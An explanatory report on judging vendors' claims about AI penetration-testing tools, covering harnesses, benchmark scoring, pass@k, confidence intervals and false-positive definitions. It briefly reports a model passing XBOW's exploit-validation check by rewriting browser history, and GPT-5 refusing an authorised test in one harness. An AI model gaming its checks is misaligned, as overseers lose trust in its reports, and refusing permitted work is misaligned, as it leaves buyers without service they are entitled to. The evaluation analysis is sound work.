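# Checking vendors' claims about AI hacking tools in regulated procurement

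## The products, the claims made for them and who buys them under rules

Offensive-security AI is software that uses an AI model to find flaws in computer systems and breaks in to show that an attacker could use them. It does some or all of the work of a penetration test, which is an attempt, authorised by the system's owner, to break into a system and report its weaknesses. Human specialists have sold these tests for decades, and AI versions have been on the market for about two years. Vendors advertise the AI versions with figures such as the number of flaws found or the share of reports that turn out to be false. A bank or public agency that buys one may have to justify the purchase to a supervisor or an auditor, so it needs to know how far it can rely on those figures.

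### One job, from scope to report

A small web shop might show logged-in customers their orders on a page whose address ends in an order number, such as 1041. If the programmer forgot to check that the order belongs to the person asking for it, a customer who changes 1041 to 1042 can read a stranger's name and address. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the owner did not intend to allow. The altered request is an exploit, a working input that uses the flaw. A finding is an entry in a test report that describes the problem, whether or not anyone has confirmed it.

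Before a test of this shop, the owner and the tester agree on the scope, which covers the addresses the tool may touch, what it must not do (such as delete orders) and who can stop it. They also agree on how much the tool can see. In black-box testing, it has no access to the shop's source code and must work from the outside. In white-box testing, it has the code and can find the missing check by opening the right file. A success rate from white-box tests is therefore weak evidence of how well the tool will work for a buyer who needs black-box testing.

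*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides a full test into reconnaissance, vulnerability scanning, exploitation, privilege escalation, lateral movement and reporting. On the shop's website, the tool first maps the pages and the software behind them. It then probes for weak spots, detects that order numbers run in sequence, and requests an order that belongs to another customer. Suppose one of the exposed orders is an old staff test with an administrator's password in the notes field. Logging in with that password is privilege escalation, because the tool gains rights it did not have. Moving from the web server to the accounts department's machine is lateral movement, which the scope of a website test often forbids.

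Every attempted exploit needs to be checked, and AI tools are known to do this poorly. The shop might answer the altered request with a page that looks like an order but holds only the tester's own data. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, describes a review in which five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, examined 111 studies and found that agents often accept plausible-looking output as proof of success. The reviewers advise against letting one model both carry out an action and decide whether it worked. In the web shop, the tester can easily make an independent check by opening two customer accounts, hiding a unique string in an order on one, and seeing whether the string can be read from the other. The tool should then undo its changes, and the report should contain the exact request so that the shop's programmers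 can repeat it.

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge also uses a hidden string. It is a staged hacking task that a contestant solves by recovering a secret text, the flag. An organiser could make one by copying the shop, planting a flag in order 1042 and publishing the address. Adding staff laptops, a mail server and a database behind the shop would turn it into a cyber range, a simulated network for attack exercises. Both are easy to score. But CTF contestants know that a flaw exists, unlike the owner of a real shop. Researchers also note that CTF platforms typically present one target, already identified, with no active defence.

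### The model and the harness

A language model on its own produces text and cannot send a request to a web shop. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, instructions and a budget. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) presents a deliberately small harness of 630 lines of code. Its planner keeps a task list, picks the next job and hands it to an executor. The executor has the model write commands, runs them on a machine inside the target network and feeds the output back to the model. When the job ends, the executor returns a summary, and the harness discards it and its memory before starting a new one for the next job. The harness also logs each command and its cost, and it is the natural place to block forbidden actions.

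The same model can perform very differently in different harnesses. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents and ten human professionals on a live university network of about 8,000 hosts. The researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-5 in five harnesses and scored it on the difficulty and severity of the flaws it found. It earned 53.2 points in ARTEMIS, the researchers' own harness, 38.6 in OpenAI's Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent. It found nothing in the other two, because it refused the task in MAPTA and Incalmo stalled during reconnaissance. Yet on Cybench, a public set of CTF tasks, GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. A buyer who compared ARTEMIS and CyAgent only on Cybench would have missed the large gap between them on the live network.

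These are 2025 models, and the harness may matter less as models improve, as Happe and Cito expect. Figures for software-repair tasks in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) are consistent with this. The older GPT-4o scored from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored from 73.2% to 77.6%. The Claude range combines two versions of the model, so it probably overstates the remaining effect of the harness. Even so, vendors' own scores were 2–4% above the best results from open-source harnesses, and the survey attributes this advantage to harness tuning rather than to the model.

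### Three things on sale

Buyers can pay for a general model, an autonomous tool or a human service that uses AI. Some regulated firms use general models directly. Goldman Sachs already uses Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Astra to search its internal systems for flaws, according to 董's *企业修漏洞速度赶不上AI找漏洞，银行、能源巨头掀起网络安全支出潮*, a Chinese account of The Information's *‘Nobody’s Ready’*. An autonomous tool combines a model, either the vendor's own or another company's, with a harness and a reporting system. In a human service, people run the test and are responsible for it, and AI helps with parts of the work. CREST, a not-for-profit body that accredits cybersecurity firms, has surveyed such providers. In its *AI in Penetration Testing*, 47% of organisations use AI for reporting and 44% for scanning, but only 9% report autonomous, agent-based testing.

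Industry terms blur these differences. XBOW, which sells autonomous testing, acknowledges in its guide *10 Red Flags to Investigate When Evaluating AI Pentesting Vendors* (2026) that there is no consensus on what "AI pentesting" entails. The phrase may mean a language model wrapped around an old scanner, or an agent that plans a whole attack.

Evidence for one product easily ends up in the brochure for another. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that in December 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult cyber range that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. This is strong evidence about the two models, but much weaker evidence about a tool that calls one of them through a different harness, with a smaller budget and tighter limits on what it may do. It is no evidence about a consultancy whose staff use one of the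 models to draft reports. A consultancy's good reputation also does not extend to an autonomous product it launches later, because that reputation rests on its people.

### The usual forms of claim

Vendors tend to make their case in one of four ways. Two of these are a benchmark score, which is the share of a fixed set of tasks that the tool solved, and a count of the flaws it has found. These counts have become very large. According to 董, Lee Klarich of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that builds such models into its products, said that about a dozen firms with access to Mythos found more than 37,000 new flaws in open-source software within a month. Reports of new open-source flaws from all sources had totaled about 1,500 the month before. Not all of the 37,000 were serious, and not all had been confirmed.

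Some vendors promise few or no false positives. XBOW, itself a vendor, lists "zero false positives" among its red flags and tells buyers to ask whether the vendor validates each finding with a working exploit. An exploit can show that a reported flaw is real, but not how many flaws the tool missed. A tool that reports only what it can exploit may well avoid false positives by leaving out real flaws that it can't exploit.

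The claim of equality with human testers is the most persuasive to a non-specialist and the hardest to interpret. Lin and colleagues wrote that ARTEMIS outperformed nine of their ten professionals. The version that did so ran on a mixture of models and had 9 valid findings out of 11, while two of the humans had 13 valid findings each. Counting only valid findings, ARTEMIS would have come third, ahead of eight people. It came second because the researchers' own scoring formula gives extra weight to difficult and severe flaws. There are decent reasons for such weights, but the "nine of ten" result is specific to that formula, that network and the first ten hours of work. The version of ARTEMIS that ran on GPT-5 alone beat only half of the humans.

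### Why regulated buyers cannot easily judge

Banks, public agencies, card processors and operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids often buy penetration tests because a law, supervisor or industry standard calls for them. UK financial regulators choose firms for supervised tests of their defences under a scheme called CBEST. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a firm may also ask for a test itself, the regulator may request one after an incident, and outside companies supply both the intelligence about likely attackers and the penetration test. Several of the people who read the results will therefore not have watched the test.

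A security report with no serious findings can mean that the system is secure or that the tool is weak. Suppose 50 of 100 web shops have a serious flaw. A strong tool that catches nine flaws in ten will miss 5 and, assuming no false alarms, issue 55 clean reports, 9% of them wrong. A weak tool that catches three in ten will miss 35 and issue 85 clean reports, 41% of them wrong. Clean reports from the two tools look the same, so a shop owner who does not know the tool's hit rate cannot tell which error rate applies.

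Human testing has the same problem. The ten professionals on the university network found 49 different flaws between them, but individual totals ranged from 3 to 13. Most of the testers found the same two flaws, and nearly every other flaw was found by only one or two people. One tester submitted just three findings, all valid. A buyer who had hired only that person would have received a report with no false findings that missed at least 46 flaws. Some of the AI agents also stopped very early. Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes, while the humans kept finding flaws throughout their sessions of about ten hours.

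Buyers learn slowly from such mistakes. They find out about a missed flaw when another tester or a criminal finds it, perhaps years later, and if nobody ever exploits the flaw, the tool's reputation doesn't suffer. Buyers who test mainly because they are required to may also be tempted to prefer the supplier whose reports are short.

### Demand and trust in late 2026

Demand has grown because the number of known flaws has grown. Hendrix and Faler (2026) noted in *Bugmageddon?* that the year's count of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025, and that Bank of America had brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws Mythos found. According to 董, Goldman Sachs executives were discussing whether spending on AI for security would soon overtake spending on AI for programming.

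Surveys of trust need more careful reading, since most come from companies with something to sell. The security vendor Intruder surveyed 500 security and engineering leaders in the US and UK for The Hacker News' *Quality Isn’t The Main Worry About AI Pentesting* (2026). It found that 55% already used AI pentesting across their environment and that only a quarter named quality among their biggest barriers. More named data privacy (40%), safety on live systems (36%) and doubts about whether auditors and regulators would accept the reports (28%). Cobalt, which sells penetration tests with human experts, got less favourable results. Muncaster (2026), in *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%*, reported from Cobalt's surveys of around 450 professionals that the share of organisations relying entirely on AI automation fell from 29% to 9% in a year, and that 78% of respondents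 said fully automated scanners had missed critical flaws.

Each vendor's result suits its product, but the two sets of figures are compatible, because an organisation can use AI everywhere without ever relying on it alone. I would put more weight on a finding in Intruder's data that does not obviously help its sales case. When asked what would most damage their trust, 25% of respondents chose a lack of visibility into what the tool had tested, and 21% chose a lack of reproducible proof.

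Providers of supervised tests for the financial sector are more cautious than either survey might suggest. CREST questioned 26 firms that carry out threat-led penetration tests, which imitate the attackers most likely to target a particular client. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves*, reported that 81% of them had moved beyond experimenting with AI, but that none of the 11 regulated providers that answered the question lets AI test on its own authority. According to 商傳媒's *資安滲透測試大舉導入AI 最新調查* (2026), 85% expect AI requirements in future procurement contracts. The sample is small, and CREST has an interest in the subject because it accredits providers for AI-enabled testing. Still, the firms had little commercial reason to understate their use of AI.

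Contract requirements will help only if they specify the right evidence. If a vendor advertises an agent that "exploits 95% of vulnerabilities", the buyer has to find out what the vendor counted. The 95% may refer to known flaws or to CTF tasks, solved at the first attempt or at the best of ten. The choice of targets matters as much, because practice challenges with published solutions differ from a bank's payment system. It also matters who chose the targets and checked the answers. Finally, the figure has to hold for the product the vendor will deliver, which can change while keeping the same name. The software company UiPath recently cut its spending on Mythos and other commercial models by moving to cheaper open ones, and a vendor under the same cost pressure could do likewise after the contract is signed.

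## How an exploit-finding rate is counted

An exploit-finding rate is the number of vulnerabilities or tasks that a tool exploited divided by the number that were eligible. The same tool's rate can change by tens of percentage points depending on what qualifies as a success, which tasks count, how much help the tool gets and how many attempts it gets.

### What qualifies as a success

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills. In the web shop described earlier, exploiting the missing check is trivial once the tool has found it. In a browser or an operating system, exploiting a flaw can be much harder than finding it. The security company Forescout tested 50 AI models in 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*, all of them completed its vulnerability research tasks, but only half could produce working exploits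 on their own. A vendor could quote either 100% or 50% from that study in a brochure, but both figures are percentages of models that succeeded, not of flaws found or exploited.

Many benchmarks don't test whether a model can find flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes how the main ones work. CyberGym gives the model a description of each of 1,507 historical flaws, and the model has to write code that crashes the affected program. ExploitBench also supplies descriptions, for 41 flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine, and gives full marks only for arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run whatever code they like. SCONE-Bench gives the model the code of a smart contract (a program that controls cryptocurrency), and the model must find the flaw itself. A tool could do well on CyberGym and still be poor at penetration testing, which requires finding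 flaws without a description.

Anthropic's Mythos shows how much skill at finding flaws can differ from skill at exploiting them. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits, but was less sure about its advantage in finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, tried Mythos and got one low-severity flaw and four false alarms, though other AI scanners had already checked curl and there may have been little left to find. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* reports that Mythos turned a set of Firefox flaws into 181 usable attacks, against two for Anthropic's previous flagship. The comparison is impressive, but 181 is a count of successes, not a rate, and the same essay says the public has seen only "a highlight reel of spectacular successes".

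### Which tasks go into the denominator

CVE-Bench consists of 40 web applications with known flaws, but OpenAI runs only 34 of them. A tool that exploits 30 of those 34 and would fail on the other six would have a rate of 88% on OpenAI's subset and 75% on the full set.

There can be good reasons to drop tasks from a benchmark. ExploitGym contains 898 real flaws, but its creators estimated that only 60–70% of them allow arbitrary code execution in the default setting. Epoch AI therefore divides by about 584 instead of 898, so a model with 292 successes scores 50% rather than 33%. The smaller denominator is probably fairer, but a vendor that removes "broken" tasks after seeing its results can remove the ones its tool failed. A buyer should therefore ask which tasks the vendor dropped, why, and when.

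How the flaws are distributed across files also matters. In *MultiVulnBench*, Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues report that language models detect single flaws almost perfectly, but that their recall, the share of real flaws they report, falls sharply as the number of flaws in a file grows. A benchmark with one flaw per task can't measure this drop.

### Hints, source code and budget

Soon after Anthropic published examples of flaws that Mythos had found, the security company AISLE gave the relevant snippets of code to other models. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that all eight models tested caught a memory flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* describes a harder test, in which five models had to find the vulnerability in a whole file from OpenBSD, a related system. Each model tried eight times, and none gave a completely correct answer.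 The two tests used different flaws, so comparing them doesn't show how much the snippets helped, but choosing the right snippet is already much of the search.

The scoring rule also made a large difference in Semgrep's test. The best model, Qwen 3.6-plus, named the right function in all eight attempts but presented it as the main finding in only one. Its rate is 100% or 12.5%, depending on whether a mention is enough.

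Escape's *Benchmarking AI Pentesting Tools* clearly shows differences in access and running time. In April 2026, Escape, which sells an AI penetration tester, ran its own product and four alternatives against Duck Store, a deliberately vulnerable web shop with 20 known flaws. A flaw counted only if the tool exploited it or gave a clear, reproducible proof.

| Tool | Model | Source code | Run time | Flaws found, of 20 |
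|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | Escape's own | No | 4 hours | 15 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 10 minutes | 14 |
| PentAGI | DeepSeek v3.2 | No | 4 hours | 9 |
| Shannon | DeepSeek v3.2 | Yes | 6 hours | 6 |
| Strix | DeepSeek v3.2 | No | 2 hours | 1 |

All five tools received login details and a description of the site's programming interface, which an outside attacker might not have. Only Shannon received the source code, which it requested as input, and it still came fourth. Escape's product found one more flaw than Claude Code but took 24 times as long. A one-hour limit might well have changed the order at the top.

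### Several attempts at the same task

AI agents don't behave identically each time, so a tool may fail a task today and solve it tomorrow. Researchers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A tool that succeeds on 20% of single attempts reaches 67% at pass@5, 89% at pass@10 and 97% at pass@16.

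Published pass@k scores use different values of k. In the benchmarks that Epoch AI compiled, the UK's AI Security Institute reports pass@1 for its CTF tasks, Anthropic's SCONE-Bench score is pass@8, and OpenAI uses pass@16 for its cyber ranges. For its CTF tasks, OpenAI makes 16 runs and reports pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts". If that means the best 12 of the 16 runs, a task solved in only one run gets full credit. The same task would score 75% if averaged over every possible set of 12 runs, and about 6% at pass@1.

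A buyer also can't work backwards from pass@10 to pass@1. One tool might solve the same 20 of 100 tasks every time and never solve the other 80. Its pass@1 and pass@10 are both 20%. Another might have a 40% chance per attempt on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest. Its pass@1 is also 20%, but its pass@10 is about 50%. The 89% from the formula is the most that a tool with an average of 20% can reach in ten independent attempts, and only if all the tasks are equally hard for it.

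Repeated attempts are a legitimate way to use a tool. Semgrep points out that ten runs of a model can make financial sense if each costs a tenth as much. But the buyer gets the pass@10 result only by paying for ten runs and checking what they produce. Checking is immediate in a CTF challenge, where the flag shows which attempt worked, while on a bank's website somebody has to sort through ten reports.

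### How much chance there is in a score

In a small test, luck can push a tool's score above or below its underlying rate. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. In the "exact" version, used here, each end of the range is the underlying rate that would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed only one time in 40.

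Cobalt's *We Scored 99% on AI Pentesting Benchmarks* reports that the vendor's agents solved 103 of 104 challenges in a public set made by XBOW. The exact confidence interval runs from roughly 95% to nearly 100%, so luck cannot explain much of the score, but the interval accounts only for luck. Cobalt reached 103 with a version of its agents that it had tuned to the benchmark and never shipped, so the score does not describe a product that anyone can buy. Cobalt also saw the agents get worse on real applications as the tuning went on.

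Escape's comparison is too small to rank Escape against Claude Code. Escape scored 15 out of 20, with a confidence interval of about 51–91%, and Claude Code scored 14 out of 20, with an interval of about 46–88%. The comparison does separate both tools from Strix, which had one success and an interval that ends at about 25%.

Overlapping intervals don't settle whether the tools differ. Because both tools faced the same flaws, it is more informative to compare the flaws that only one of them found. Escape says that its product found three flaws that no other tool found, so it shared at most 12 with Claude Code, which must have found at least two that Escape's product missed. A three-to-two split gives a buyer little reason to prefer either tool, because chance could produce it as easily as three heads in five coin tosses. The uncertainty is larger still because Escape, as it acknowledges, ran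 each tool only once, and because flaws in one application are not independent. For example, a tool that can't stay logged in will miss many of them together.

### How researchers report their tests

Academic experiments are often small. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 19 papers describing 18 prototypes and found that the median test had 15 tasks. A prototype that solves 12 of 15 tasks scores 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 52% to 96%.

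Most of the papers that gave a number of runs reported about five per model. Only about half stated how long a run could last, and the limits they gave ranged from 15 to 60 steps or from 10 minutes to 48 hours. Every paper reported success as all or nothing, and only six also tracked intermediate steps. In the others, an agent that broke in but failed at the last step scored the same zero as one that never got started. Cybench can track intermediate steps through an optional mode in which the model answers a series of questions, such as which files contain the account credentials, but Happe and Cito note that these questions guide the model and so change its performance.

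One literature review recommends at least five runs per model and a limit of at least 32 steps. These numbers come from averages in the reviewed papers, not from a calculation of the precision needed. Five runs are few, since a tool with a 20% chance of success per attempt will fail all five about a third of the time.

The review covers papers up to May 2025, and practice may have improved since. However, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) still argues that reports of AI-discovered flaws need both numerators and denominators. It recommends giving separate figures for raw candidates, candidates left after removing duplicates, submitted reports and accepted findings, along with the number of runs and the cost of the failed ones.

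### Real software has no answer key

All of these rates require knowing how many flaws there are. That number can be unknown even for machines built for practice. Metasploitable2, a training machine, contains more kinds of weakness than one of the papers that used it listed. Happe and Cito point out that this invalidates any figure for the share found. GOAD, a simulated Windows network for training, offers dozens of possible attack paths and has no authoritative list of them.

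For real software, researchers first have to build a list of flaws. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* uses 275 labels in four codebases for flaws like the one in the web shop. A person reviewed every label, so the labels are trustworthy, but the list may be incomplete. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) instead uses the findings of Snyk's own code scanner as its list. The scanner therefore scores 100% on every type of flaw, while one configuration of Claude Opus 4.6 scores 100% on SQL injection (smuggling commands into a database query) and 8% on missing resource limits. These percentages measure agreement with Snyk's scanner. A real flaw that Claude found but the scanner missed would not be on the list, so it could not raise Claude's score.

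A study by Echo, which sells hardened open-source software, suggests how much one tool's list of findings can leave out. According to the company's account in IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on three widely used open-source projects, with the same harness and validation process. The models produced 446 raw findings. Mitchell (2026) explains in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that Echo then removed repeats, unreachable issues, documented behaviour and false positives. That left 121 distinct potential issues, of which 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two and one by all three. On average, each model found about 48 of the 121.

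Echo has a commercial interest in this result, since its own product runs several models. The 121 issues are also only potential ones. Smith (2026) reports in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* that the models rated 55 of them High or Critical, and Echo tried to exploit each of those. Echo confirmed 31 at High severity. Another 11 worked but did less damage than the model had claimed, and 13 did not work. Echo's press release divided the 31 by all 121 issues and reported that 26% held up. Its researcher told Smith that the fairer figure was 31 out of 55, or 56%. GLM-5.3, one of the three models under test, wrote the exploits, so some of the failures may have been due to GLM's exploits rather than the reported issues.

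SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* also found low overlap, as Echo's test did. It counted 53 categories of vulnerability across two codebases, and only two of those categories were caught by all four models, though one model ran on only one of the codebases.

### Estimating what every tool missed

Ecologists who count species face the same problem, and capture-recapture partly solves it. Suppose someone catches 50 fish in a pond, marks them and puts them back. If 10 of the next 40 fish caught are marked, the 50 marked fish are probably about a quarter of the total, so the pond probably holds about 200 fish. Less overlap between the catches would imply a larger population.

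The Chao2 estimator extends this idea to several samples. Khalighifar, Jiménez and colleagues (2020), in *Inventory statistics meet big data*, give it as

S_obs + ((T − 1)/T) × Q1²/(2 × Q2),

where S_obs is the number of different species seen, T the number of samples, Q1 the number of species in exactly one sample and Q2 the number in exactly two. With Echo's three models as the samples and the potential issues as the species, the estimate is

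121 + (2/3) × 100²/(2 × 20) ≈ 288.

By this estimate, the three models together missed about 167 issues, and each model found on average about 17% of the total. *Thirty years of progeny from Chao’s inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) describes the underlying result as a lower bound, so the true total might be higher. But that guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because Echo had three samples, and *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* states that the proof for a closely related estimator holds as the sample grows without limit.

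False issues would push the estimate up. Khalighifar and colleagues simulated a community of 100 species and added 10 false ones that were on average a million times rarer than the real ones. The estimate settled at the correct 100, then drifted upwards once the false species began to appear. In Echo's data, a false issue will usually come from a single model, so it adds to Q1, which the formula squares. Echo's attempts to exploit severe issues failed for 24% of them. If the same share of the 100 single-model issues were false, removing them would lower the estimate from 288 to about 193.

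The estimate could also be wrong if the models' lists depend on one another, which Theodoro (2026) describes as the main known weakness of capture-recapture in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*. The estimate comes out too low if all three models target the same easy flaws, because their lists overlap more, and too high if they search in different places. Smith gives an example of the second case from Echo's study, a flaw that only Mythos found. GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it while looking for another kind of attack.

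The estimate can be badly wrong even if the models search independently. Suppose the projects contain 200 real issues, and one model has a 50% chance of finding each one, while the other two each have a 10% chance. On average, 99 issues would be found by only one model, 19 by two and one by all three. This is almost exactly what Echo observed, but the Chao2 estimate would be 291 rather than 200. Three equally good models, each with a one-in-six chance of finding each of 288 issues, would produce nearly the same pattern. Separate totals for each model would help distinguish these two cases, but, as Theodoro notes, any such estimate rests on an assumption that the data cannot test.

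## How a false-positive rate is counted and findings are confirmed

A tool can report flaws that don't exist, and the buyer pays for the time staff spend on each one. In *AI pentesting in 2026*, a survey of 158 security practitioners by the vendor Pentest-Tools.com, 63% ranked the false-positive rate above cost when evaluating AI penetration testing software. But vendors define the term differently, and the same set of results can have a "false-positive rate" of 1% or 92% depending on the definition.

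### One name for different rates

Strictly, the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a tool wrongly flags. Precision is the share of the tool's findings that are real, and the false discovery rate is the share that are false. If TP is the number of real flaws reported, FP the number of false findings and TN the number of harmless cases that the tool correctly leaves alone, then

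false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

false discovery rate = FP / (TP + FP) = 1 − precision.

Suppose a program has 10,000 places where a flaw could occur, and 10 of them contain one. A tool with 90% sensitivity (it flags nine in ten real flaws) and a 1% false-positive rate will flag 9 real flaws and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless places. About 8% of its findings (9 of 109) are real, which is its precision, and about 92% are wrong, which is its false discovery rate. The vendor can still truthfully advertise "1% false positives", because the tool flags only 1% of the harmless places.

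This happens because flaws are rare. Dolan-Gavitt illustrated this with a medical quiz in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk for XBOW at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. If one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. In the 10,000-place program, a tool that finds 9 real flaws can report only one false finding to reach 90% precision, which means a false-positive rate of about 0.01%. On a benchmark where half the cases are flawed, the original tool would have a precision of 99%. A buyer therefore can't expect a benchmark's precision to carry over to code in which flaws are much rarer.

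The strict false-positive rate depends on what counts as a case. A hundred false findings are 1% of 10,000 functions but 0.1% of 100,000 lines of code. In a penetration test of a live website, nobody can list all the harmless cases, so a "false-positive rate" from customers' systems is usually a false discovery rate.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, estimated false discovery rates on 24 open-source projects and modules. For C/C++ code, the rate was 9% for OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, 74% for Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, and 86% for CodeQL, a conventional code scanner. For Java, the rates were 32%, 82% and 77%, in the same order. Codex's 9% is based on two false warnings out of 22, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 29%. Codex also first labelled every tool's warnings, including its own, which could have favoured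 it. This is a smaller concern than the sample size, because the researchers checked 621 labels by hand and found 94% of them correct, and their sampling rule should have covered nearly all of Codex's own warnings.

### Confirmation by ordinary code

Asking more AI models for their opinion does not reliably weed out false findings. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to argue against the claim, all agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a particular flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist. Letting an agent run commands doesn't solve the problem either. Dolan-Gavitt showed an example in which an agent made a quoting mistake in a command and read the password file on its own machine.

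XBOW requires the agent to supply evidence, which a program that uses no AI then checks. The program either looks for a secret that the agent could have obtained only by breaking in, or tries to reproduce an effect that the target should not allow.

To test for a flaw that exposes files, the tester saves a long random string, called a canary, on the server outside the folders that the website makes public. The agent attacks the site and submits any string it recovers. The program compares it with the original, and a match shows that the agent accessed the file, because nobody could realistically guess the string. A canary in a database works the same way for SQL injection. One on an internal web server can reveal server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks the public server into fetching pages that outsiders can't reach.

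The program doesn't need a canary to confirm cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run a script in another visitor's browser. The agent submits a web address that it expects to trigger the script. The program opens it in an automated browser, waits for a pop-up with an agreed message, and checks that the pop-up comes from the target site. For SQL injection, the agent can submit two requests, one that makes the database pause for one second and one that makes it pause for five. The program sends both itself and measures the difference in response time.

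These checks are easier to fool than canaries. XBOW's scripting check at first accepted addresses that began with "javascript:", which run a script in the browser even if the target has no flaw. In another version, XBOW had turned off the browser's normal separation between websites, and the model passed the check by rewriting the browser's history. A vendor's promise that code confirms every finding is therefore only as reliable as that code. Canaries need the system owner's cooperation. A vendor often lacks this when it hunts for flaws on other companies' websites, but a buyer can provide it when testing its own systems.

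### What strict confirmation leaves out

Code can confirm a flaw well if exploiting it leaves clear evidence, such as reading a secret file, running a command on the server or injecting a database query. Dolan-Gavitt lists business-logic flaws and flaws that expose other users' records, like the one in the web shop's order pages, as hard to confirm automatically. A canary in another customer's order can show that the order is readable, but somebody first has to decide that it should be private. On a public procurement site, letting visitors read each other's bids might be intentional. XBOW found an access flaw in the project-management software Redmine, but only after people had chosen where to plant the canaries.

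Flaws in business logic can be even harder to confirm. If a customer can redeem a voucher twice, no secret leaks and the server does nothing technically forbidden. Whether this is a flaw depends on the shop's rules, which may not be written down. Practitioners quoted in ITPro's *I bought the tool to save time* consistently named poor understanding of business logic as AI's biggest limitation.

Stricter evidence requirements also miss more real flaws. To confirm that an attacker can read files, a program could require one request that returns the server's password file. Dolan-Gavitt notes that this lets through more false findings than requiring a script that can fetch any file by name. But the script requirement would reject a real flaw that exposes only one folder. In the 10,000-place example, suppose a check rejects all 100 false findings but can confirm only 6 of the 9 real ones. Precision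 rises from 8% to 100%, while sensitivity falls from 90% to 60%. A buyer who sees only the confirmed findings won't know about the other three real flaws, so it is worth asking for a separate list of unconfirmed findings.

AI filters involve the same trade-off. In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) asked agents to identify the false alerts in a sample of 50 CodeQL alerts from real Java projects. GPT-5 in the OpenHands harness caught 93% of the false alerts, the best result in the test, but it also dismissed 12 of the 18 real flaws it judged. DeepSeek Chat in the same harness dismissed none of the 19 real flaws but caught only 39% of the false alerts. A vendor could advertise the 93% without disclosing that the filter also dismissed two-thirds of the real flaws.

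### Which rejected findings count as false

Buyers reject findings for several reasons, not all of which mean the tool was wrong. Suppose a tool reports 100 findings about the web shop and the owner accepts 40. The other 60 might break down as follows.

| Reason for rejection | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False | 15 | The "stranger's order" is the tester's own |
| Duplicate | 20 | One missing check, reported again for other pages |
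| Unreachable | 10 | A flaw in old code that no request can trigger |
| Intended behaviour | 5 | Anyone can read product reviews |
| Too minor | 10 | An error message reveals a version number |

Counting only the strictly false findings gives a false discovery rate of 15%. Removing the duplicates first raises it to 15 out of 80, or 19%. Adding the unreachable and intended cases makes it 38%, and counting every rejected finding makes it 60%. A vendor can honestly report any of these figures if it explains the rule. The 60% is the most relevant to a bank whose staff must answer every finding in writing, while the 15% better indicates how often the tool reports flaws that don't exist.

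Published figures often combine these reasons, as Echo's did when it cut 446 raw findings to 121. According to *Refute-or-Promote*, the confirmed share of reports to curl's bug bounty fell below 5%, but this doesn't mean the rest all described imaginary flaws.

False findings can be duplicates too. In Li and colleagues' study, CodeQL issued 6,345 warnings about a single project, gpac, and 4,827 of them came from one coding habit. The project's functions never return an empty pointer, so its programmers leave out a check that CodeQL looks for. Because these false warnings share one cause, a single change to the scanner's settings might fix them all.

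The false-positive rate also depends on the ground truth, the list of vulnerabilities that the organisers treat as real. Li and colleagues also ran the tools on older C/C++ code with known flaws, where only 66 of Codex's 163 warnings matched the list, a false discovery rate of 60%, compared with 9% on the current projects. The different code may explain part of the gap, but the counting also differed. On the older code, a warning about a real flaw that was missing from the list counted as false, while on the current projects each sampled warning was judged individually.

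### What a claim of zero can show

Pentest-Tools.com states in *We brought AI Pentests to DEF CON. Here's what practitioners actually said* that its product delivers only validated exploits, "with zero false positives", and that testing supports the claim. XBOW warns buyers about such promises, although it used the phrase in the title of its own Black Hat talk the year before.

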